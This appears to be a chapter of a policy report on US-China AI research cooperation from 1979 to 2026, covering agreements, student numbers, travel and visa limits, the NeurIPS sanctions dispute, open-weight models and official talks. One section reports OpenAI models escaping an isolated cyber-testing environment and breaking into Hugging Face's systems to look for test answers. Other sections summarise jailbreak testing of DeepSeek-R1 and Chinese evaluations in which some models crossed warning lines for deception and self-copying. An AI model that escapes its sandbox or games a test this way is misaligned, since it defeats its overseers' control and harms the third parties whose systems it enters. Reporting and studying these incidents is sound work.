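On 31 January 1979, weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) calls it the first major agreement between the two governments and says Washington wanted closer ties with China to counter the Soviet Union. According to VOA, the agreement covered fields including agriculture, energy, space, health and scholarly exchange.

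The agreement between the two governments also encouraged universities and laboratories to work together. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits this official approval with increasing cooperation at every level, from graduate students to established laboratories. China's economic opening would have sent many students abroad anyway, but a Chinese university in 1980 would hardly have sent its staff to a recently hostile country without some sign that its government approved. The official agreement came before this unofficial contact, whereas Track 2 organisers hope that unofficial contact will lead to official agreements.

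The United States and China normally renewed their science and technology agreement every five years. In August 2023 the Biden administration agreed to extend it by only six months, and did so again in February 2024, according to Han and Razdan of the *South China Morning Post*. The second extension ran out before the negotiators had finished. They signed a revised text on 13 December 2024 and backdated it to 27 August, so it should last until August 2029.

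The new text is much narrower. A State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that it was limited to basic research between the two governments, such as earthquake sensor data. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, lists climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality among the fields the text covers. The text excludes work on "critical and emerging technologies", which the magazine says include AI, semiconductors and quantum computing. McKenzie (2024), of the American Institute of Physics, reports that it adds rules to protect researchers' safety and strengthens provisions on transparency and equal data sharing.

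An American agency and a Chinese ministry therefore could not easily use the agreement for a joint project on testing language models, even if the only purpose was safety. According to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the State Department said the agreement does not facilitate the "development" of such technologies. A lawyer might argue that a safety test isn't development, but a cautious official probably wouldn't. Two professors can still write a paper on the subject together, because the agreement does not regulate universities, but they can't cite it as a sign that their governments want them to.

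Republicans in Congress objected even to the narrower version. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) concedes that China has probably gained more from the agreement, but argues that the United States now has more to gain because China leads in several fields. If that is right, the US government excluded AI from the agreement just as Chinese work on it was becoming more useful to Americans.

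### Students, papers and researchers

The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at about 373,000 in 2019/20 and has fallen every year since, according to 中国侨网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). The figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey of American universities by the non-profit Institute of International Education, and include graduates who stay to work for a period under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Childs (2026), writing for the institute, puts the latest year's total at 254,458, down 4% from the year before. 知识分子's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026) gives the earlier figures for each level of study.

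| Chinese students in the United States | 2019/20 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | about 148,000 | 74,594 | −50% |
| Graduate students | about 137,000 | 114,043 | −17% |
| OPT and non-degree students | about 88,000 | about 66,000 | −25% |
| Total | about 373,000 | 254,458 | −32% |

Undergraduates account for more than three-fifths of the decline. The number of graduate students, who do much of the research in American AI laboratories, has fallen far less. A preliminary survey of more than 800 universities in autumn 2026 found 15% fewer new international students than a year earlier, although this figure covers all countries, not just China.

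The decline began when the pandemic closed borders and has continued in the years since they reopened. 知识分子, a Chinese science outlet, also blames political tension and an American visa ban from 2020. But the ban applies to graduate students and researchers, so it can't directly explain why the number of undergraduates halved. Cost and better alternatives probably matter more to undergraduates. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, an American association for international education, said students have more choices than they did ten years ago and that some are going to China instead.

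The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that research cooperation between China and the United States in AI peaked in 2019. The finding comes from Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of academic papers. The share of joint papers has declined in recent years, and she sees two clusters forming, one around each country.

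Such counts normally use the institutions that authors list. A Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh who writes a paper with a supervisor there adds nothing to the total, but a professor with posts in both countries can produce a "joint" paper alone. The joint share can also fall while the number of joint papers rises, because researchers in each country are publishing more papers that aren't joint. Articles with a corresponding author in China made up 40% of what the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, about double the 2020 share. This growth may explain some of the decline in the joint share, though Zhang's date for the peak fits what researchers describe. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries.

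The best-known data on where AI researchers move come from MacroPolo, a now-closed American think tank. It recorded where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their first degree and where they worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. This seems to be mainly because more new researchers built careers in China, rather than because established ones left the United States. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one.

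A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find. Li, an analyst at the Singapore school RSIS, expects this division to continue. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li says that elite researchers and founders may still have the connections to cross borders, but students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs may find it harder. Li says "what stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the practical knowledge people pick up by working together and rarely write down.

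### American restrictions

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with China, not stolen secrets. In January 2021, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, for allegedly hiding such links when he applied for a government grant. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later. They won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, but The Wire China's interviews suggest that its effects have lasted. Ren said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, though no general rule forbids it.

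The visa ban, Proclamation 10043, has been in force since 2020. It can bar Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have studied or worked at an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. The United States has refused visas to students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The test depends on where applicants have studied or worked and takes little account of what they plan to study, so a Beihang graduate who wants to work on making AI systems more honest may face the same refusal as one interested in missile guidance.

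The Trump administration has since tried to add rules for students from every country. In July 2026 it announced a four-year limit on most stays, which is shorter than many doctorates. A federal court blocked the rule in September before it took effect. In October the administration proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first application to Optional Practical Training (OPT). More than 61,000 Chinese graduates are in the programme.

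Congress has pressed American universities to end partnerships with Chinese ones. In September 2024, House Republicans published an investigation that accused American universities of helping China's military research through joint institutes. Georgia Tech announced the same month that it would end its partnership with Tianjin University, which was on the US Entity List. The University of Michigan closed its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025, after the chairman of the House committee on China asked it to. Universities that depend on federal grants have good reason to end these partnerships before Congress forces them to.

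### Chinese restrictions

The first reports that China was discouraging its AI experts from travelling came in early 2025. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the authorities feared experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain executives and use them to bargain with Beijing. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued warnings, but there was no formal ban.

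By May 2026 China had tightened its travel controls. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed people as saying that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Beijing had long applied such controls to staff of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. From July, new investment rules also limited companies' ability to send technical staff to work abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

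Regulations that took effect on 15 September let China stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses them only from actual cases. Two weeks after the regulations took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families it affected.

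These accounts rest mostly on anonymous sources, but Bloomberg's reports and the published regulations are consistent. The restrictions matter for unofficial talks because the large Chinese developers were already hard to involve. A DeepSeek researcher invited to a meeting in Geneva may now need approval from an official who has little to gain by granting it. The regulations took effect in the same month that Beijing agreed to an official AI dialogue with Washington, so the Chinese government was tightening its control over who could join unofficial talks while opening an official channel.

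### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the places where Chinese and American AI researchers meet most often. About 25,000 people attended in 2025, and the conference accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted, according to KrASIA. Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among accepted authors, and China overtook the United States that year in the number of papers presented.

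On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook for the next conference. It ruled out papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury. Until then NeurIPS had applied only the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which names people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the tool covered much more. It included companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, which Americans may not invest in but can often deal with in other ways. The rule confused even the press, and a summary in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named the SDN list, which NeurIPS had already been using.

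China reacted quickly. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (詹, 2026) reports that the federation threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Senior researchers gave up their roles at the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", according to Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

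In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said that applicants for its own projects could no longer offer NeurIPS 2026 papers as their representative work. CAST would still recognise such papers once a Chinese scientific society had evaluated them.

NeurIPS gave way later the same day, according to Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters. It restored the old rule, under which only the SDN list applied. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. That is believable, because the broader rule made little legal sense, but the protests probably explain why the organisers corrected it within four days.

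CAST did not reverse its own decision. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing post at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers in 2026 because they feared this would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive.

The break was far from complete. A Peking University scientist helps run the 2026 conference's tutorials, and Liu Tie-Yan, who heads Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu as the first scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give one at the main venue. Liu, a senior scientist who spent two decades at Microsoft, took less of a risk in accepting than a junior researcher who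 needs CAST's approval for a grant would have. The boycott also makes NeurIPS a poorer source of data on AI talent, since Chinese scientists who stayed away in protest will appear to have dropped out of the top group.

### Security and safety research

American officials have good reasons for restrictions. Some Chinese universities work closely with the military, and an American professor has no good way to find out what a visiting student's former laboratory does. Much useful knowledge in AI has both civilian and military uses, as Guest and Williams warned organisers of Track 2 talks. Chinese officials have similar worries about their own experts, and each country has accused the other of stealing the capabilities of its AI models.

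Critics answer that researchers lose more than they protect. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that it would be a "massive loss" if scientists retreated into separate regions. He said Western researchers had invented the basic design of today's language models, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had since changed how others build them. The argument is in one respect stronger for safety, because people elsewhere may also suffer if a Chinese developer loses control of an AI system. Americans therefore benefit when Chinese laboratories know how to test for that danger. The tacit knowledge Li describes matters here because people who have run such tests know which results are misleading, and published papers often leave that out.

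The damage to safety research is hard to measure. Zhang's study covers AI in general, and a fall in joint papers on image recognition would be weak evidence about work on loss of control. Restrictions on people also don't stop anyone from reading published papers. The stronger evidence is of caution that goes beyond the rules. The professor at the public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", and was very careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though his own research was public. Avoiding contact over public research protects no secrets, and clearer rules could restore some of that contact at little risk, for example by stating that American researchers may discuss published safety tests with anyone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs makes a similar case for "carefully designed" safeguards, and urges open societies not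 to copy China's coercive controls.

### Meeting somewhere else

Researchers who cannot easily visit each other's countries can meet in a third. NeurIPS is holding its 2026 conference in Sydney, with satellite meetings in Paris and Atlanta. But third countries have visa rules too. IJCAI, another large AI conference, met in Germany in August 2026. Chinese authors submitted the most papers, but many of them could not get visas to attend, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

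Singapore avoids that problem, because both Chinese and American citizens can make short visits without a visa. It also has good relations with both governments and its own AI safety institute. In April 2025 it hosted ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and used the occasion to bring together more than 100 people to discuss safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to the first Singapore Consensus, which sorted research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In January 2026, the main American AI association held its annual conference in Singapore, its first outside North America. Chinese company researchers who need permission to go abroad still need it for Singapore.

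Scientists can also work together without travelling much. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. A panel of advisers named by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD commented on the drafts, but the writers kept control of the text.

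China named Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two founders of IDAIS, served as senior advisers. Chinese scientists therefore had a formal chance to object to the report's account of the risks, which they do not have when an American institute publishes its own. They mainly reviewed the report, though, as most of its writers worked at Western institutions. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, which came out in February 2026. American scientists still contributed, but the report had become less useful as common ground for the two governments.

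### From exchange to official talks

Personal ties are the oldest way for exchange to affect relations between governments. The best example is still the case of Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged an American visit to China's nuclear test site. In AI, similar ties have led to unofficial talks. Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhang Ya-Qin took his doctorate in Washington and worked for Microsoft, so both were well placed to start a dialogue with Western scientists. No public account shows that such a tie produced a meeting or changed a position in the official AI talks. Yao has briefed Chinese officials, but as a famous scientist he would have had access to them anyway.

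Governments have been more closely involved in work on shared categories of risk. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, divides the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as unemployment. China's nominee helped to review these categories, so Chinese and American officials could both have used them to draw up an agenda, though there is no public evidence that they did. Washington's stated aim for the 2026 talks, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, fits under malicious use, but officials already had reason to worry about terrorists without the report.

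The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British safety institute's testing tool. This is a documented adoption of a common test method, though by a laboratory and not by negotiators. The institute had published Inspect as open-source software, so the Chinese team did not need a visa, a joint grant or a British co-author to use it.

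## Open-source models and code, 2020 to 2026

Inspect is one of many projects that Chinese and Western developers share online, mostly without meeting. Much of this work passes through Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads there, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Just Security reports that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, but warns that downloads don't necessarily lead to products.

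### What crosses the border

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree, because developers choose how much to publish.

| Shared work | What a foreign developer can do with it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run, inspect and change a program | The data and computing power behind a finished model |
| Weights | Run, retrain and test a model privately | The training data |
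| Technical report | Learn the method and the developer's own results | Failed attempts and tests the developer didn't run |
| Bug report or fix | Correct a fault in shared software | Details of the private system where the fault appeared |
| Outside safety test | Learn about weaknesses the developer missed or left out | The effect of any filters the developer adds to its own service |

Open weights are especially useful for safety work. A researcher in London can run a Chinese model thousands of times, retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards, and publish the results. Someone in Beijing can then repeat the test on an identical copy of the model. With a closed model, the owner can block the researcher's account or change the model between tests.

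Bug reports and fixes involve the most regular contact. A programmer describes a fault in public and proposes a correction, and the project's maintainers accept it or ask for changes. The software DeepSeek used to run its models, for example, was based on an early version of vLLM, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2025 the company promised to contribute improvements to the open-source projects it relied on. People who review each other's code for years learn whose work they can trust, but they rarely have a reason to discuss their governments.

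### The hosts and the law

Hugging Face is a company based in New York. China has blocked its site since 2023, so Chinese developers post models there for users abroad and on domestic sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, for users in China.

The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, gives shared software projects a legal home and pays for some of their staff and servers. Since 2022 it has included the PyTorch Foundation, which manages the toolkit that most AI researchers use to build models. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation's governing board in 2023, four years after the US government put the company on the Entity List.

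RISC-V International maintains a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Companies in China value it because they can use it to design chips without a licence from an American or British firm. In 2020 the organisation moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland because some members feared that American trade policy could cut them off. The move did not exempt American engineers from American law, and in 2023 members of Congress asked the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V with China.

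Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and information across borders (Cremean 2026). American export rules generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can freely obtain and share, so Huawei can download PyTorch. An American engineer may need a licence to email Huawei an unpublished fix for PyTorch, but can usually post the same fix publicly without one. The law thus encourages engineers to work together in public rather than in private.

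Financial sanctions are stricter and can reach open projects, as they nearly did with the NeurIPS conference. In October 2024 the Linux kernel's managers removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Chinese maintainers faced no such sanctions as a group, but they could see how quickly a foreign government might end their role.

The US government has also generally not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some powerful closed models but excluded weights that developers had published, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

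In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but according to Lawfare, the loss of trust among foreign users will be hard to repair. Such an order could not have switched off a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

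### DeepSeek-R1, from release to peer review

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let almost anyone use and change it. R1 produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek described the training method in a technical report. R1 attempted mathematics and programming problems, a program checked the answers, and training made successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data or the full training code. Within days, engineers at Hugging Face had started Open R1, a project to rebuild the missing parts.

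The report gave many scores for mathematics and coding but included almost nothing on safety. It mentioned safety training mainly to explain why R1 had refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and so scored poorly.

Outsiders began to fill the gap within two weeks. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated method to get around R1's safeguards, testing it on 50 harmful requests from a public test set. This was a small sample, but more than DeepSeek had published. R1 refused none of the requests. The weakness was far from unique to China, since an open-weight model from Meta failed on 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 86%, although OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview failed on only 26%.

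The US government's AI testing centre followed in September 2025 with a study of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it had some interest in the result. But DeepSeek's weights were public, so anyone could download them and check its figure.

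The same month, *Nature* published a revised account of R1 by Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek. Eight referees, including an engineer from Hugging Face, had reviewed it. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review at a leading journal. At the referees' request, the team added details about the model's training data and a long section on safety, with results from public tests, tests in dozens of languages and attempts to bypass the safeguards.

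The team rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better when combined with a separate filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. People who download the weights have to add a filter themselves. The team acknowledged that an attacker could get plans from R1 for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could remove the model's protections.

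During peer review, DeepSeek also responded to OpenAI's suggestion that it had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not deliberately done this for R1, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included text written by other companies' models. The referees could not inspect the training records to check this explanation.

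Outside testers found failures that DeepSeek had not reported, and referees got the company to describe its data and safeguards. Neither group needed a diplomatic agreement. But the full safety account came out eight months after the model's weights, too late to affect the decision to release them. It dealt mainly with harmful, illegal or biased answers, and much less with loss of control.

### Chinese safety tests

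In July 2025, along with their assessment of 18 models, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Under the framework, developers should consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause a disaster, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They then compare the model with two thresholds. If it crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, they should add safeguards and limit access. If it crosses the red line, they should stop development or release. This is close to the system that IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice.

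None of the 18 models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-copying. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The researchers published their methods in English, so foreign specialists could examine both the results and how the researchers had drawn the lines.

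Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that tests Chinese and Western models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and loss of control. The platform's risk index combines a model's capabilities with how well its safeguards work. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It reported in August, after a new version of the platform came out, that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes in the tests, so the two reports may not be comparable.

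Chinese state-affiliated researchers have published unflattering results too. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major think tank tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Such outside testing is important because Chinese developers do little on their own initiative. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of following government rules (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Several people there, who had an obvious interest in getting more chips, argued that American chip restrictions made this worse because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing.

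### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

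Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune (2026). Within a week, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were the source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal data and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and data the public uses.

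Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on its own computers. Staff used the model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days, and no sensitive data left the company.

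Several accounts give the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a larger role. Shen and Tsinghua's Xiao Qian, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), both write that it helped contain the attack. Hugging Face describes using it only to investigate, and EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says it was used after the company's staff had contained the intrusion. The model's analysis may still have helped with the clean-up, since it identified which credentials the attacker had touched.

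Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services. Its co-founder Clement Delangue wrote on X that "secrecy is not the answer" and that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. OpenAI increased its monitoring of its models' actions and written reasoning during training. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) reports that other Americans worried strict safeguards would drive customers to Chinese competitors.

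Chinese commentators presented the episode as a case for cooperation. *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who said that technology barriers could not deal with global risks. Xiao thought the episode showed the importance of working together when AI fails unexpectedly.

Hugging Face needed neither help nor permission from Zhipu to use its model, so "cooperation" is a generous description. An equally capable American open-weight model would have worked as well, and a Chinese commercial service might have refused the same requests. Zhipu had been on the US Entity List since January 2025, but this restricted what Americans could send to the company, not their use of a model it had already published. Attackers can also run the same model without anyone's safeguards.

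### Distillation and limits on Chinese models

Distillation, a routine technique, means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to make six smaller versions of R1. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's closed model against its owner's terms. They never obtain the weights, but with enough questions and answers they can copy some of the model's abilities for much less than it cost to develop them.

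In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because the account records belong to Anthropic. The argument grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that the model could compete with the latest American ones, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation later put the model about six months behind the American frontier.

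If a Chinese company copies abilities from a closed American model and publishes its own weights, anyone can use those abilities for free. This gives American officials both commercial and security reasons to object. Xiao writes that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". NPR reported that in the weeks before the September summit, the Trump administration repeated the accusations of copying and the threat of sanctions, while Beijing said Washington was following a "Cold War playbook".

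Some American officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. Tech Policy Press reported that technology companies campaigned against the idea. It agreed that a ban would be a mistake but argued that open models should still have to meet safety requirements. Congress had already taken narrower steps. According to another Lawfare article, a defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, and seven senators asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models, citing the earlier removal of Huawei equipment from American networks.

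A government can enforce such a rule on its own computers. A general ban would be much harder to enforce because many copies are already on private machines, and developers have built other models from them. A Just Security article on software exports argues that public information would get past partial limits. It recommends judging each model's risk before deciding how to release it.

China had similar suspicions about American models. Its national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model, according to Xiao.

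### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. China's commerce ministry called this a routine revision that was not aimed at any country. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) concluded that the main targets were the best models and AI agents. The ministry explained how the rules would treat different ways of taking AI abroad:

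| Form of export | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| Foreign use through a website, app or programming interface | No control on the model |
| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| Restricted model on a company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
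| Restricted model installed elsewhere abroad | Generally needs a licence |
| AI technology that generates and alters malicious code by itself | Prohibited |

Under American law, developers can normally publish their weights without telling anyone first. In China, a developer whose new model contains restricted technology would have to report the release, even if the licence were automatic and came almost at once. Officials would learn about important releases early and could later make approval harder. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models but has made clear that it can.

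The early signs were permissive. Exporters had to register some transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public had until 15 November to comment, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported, citing Yuyuan Tantian, that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian is an account linked to the state broadcaster (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026), so its operators had reason to reassure foreign customers.

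The draft also helps to explain conflicting accounts from July. Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody was pressing them to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues thought the laboratories might not yet know of the policy, officials might disagree about it, or the planned limits might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft best fits the last explanation.

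Commercial interests also favour openness for now. Free models attract users, investors and talent, and they let a company short of chips reach people it could not serve on its own computers, as Tech Policy Press points out in an article on open-weight models in China. This could change if charging for access became more profitable. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may adopt "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models.

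Some developers have already become more cautious. Concordia's briefings in September and October 2026 reported that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. In a staged release, a developer typically gives limited access first and widens it after further tests, so it can still correct problems before more people have access.

### Whether open source prepares official talks

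Shared code keeps engineers in contact when governments are not talking. It has also met one requirement for joint testing by governments, since specialists in both countries can run the same test on the same model. Chinese officials could, for example, repeat the American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 and dispute a particular result without either side handing over a secret.

The people who maintain shared software cannot negotiate on behalf of governments. A PyTorch maintainer can accept a correction from Huawei but cannot promise that the US government will ease chip controls. Even DeepSeek, which Graylin and colleagues describe as partly state-owned, has no authority to accept limits on behalf of other Chinese companies. Code reviewers also have no particular access to officials, unlike many Track 2 participants.

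The Hugging Face incident is the most plausible case of open-source work affecting the official agenda. On 3 September, Xiao used it to argue for communication about serious AI failures, a few weeks before the two governments agreed on their incident channel. But Xiao had worked on US-China talks for years and did not need the incident to think of the idea. Trump and Xi had also agreed to resume talks in May, two months before the attack.

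Open weights probably did more to give the two governments a shared problem. Washington wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's commerce ministry cited the same danger as a reason for its October controls. A Lawfare article suggests that neither government will accept everyone having access to a powerful hacking tool. The two governments could agree on that and still disagree about openness, because the easiest way for Washington to limit the danger would be to restrict the Chinese models that Beijing wants the rest of the world to use.

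## The return to official talks, 2026

Donald Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May 2026, almost exactly two years after the unproductive official AI talks in Geneva. During the visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would start talking about AI again. In September they made the talks permanent as the China-US AI Dialogue and added a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Both agreements are only a few sentences long and leave most practical questions open.

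### The Beijing summit

China's foreign ministry reported a "constructive exchange" on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina. Beijing did not confirm this timetable, and the first exchange took place about 18 weeks later.

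The governments had also not settled the purpose of the talks. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, a much vaguer goal. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists thought the promise of the new channels uncertain. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had made the two countries' discussion of AI more pragmatic.

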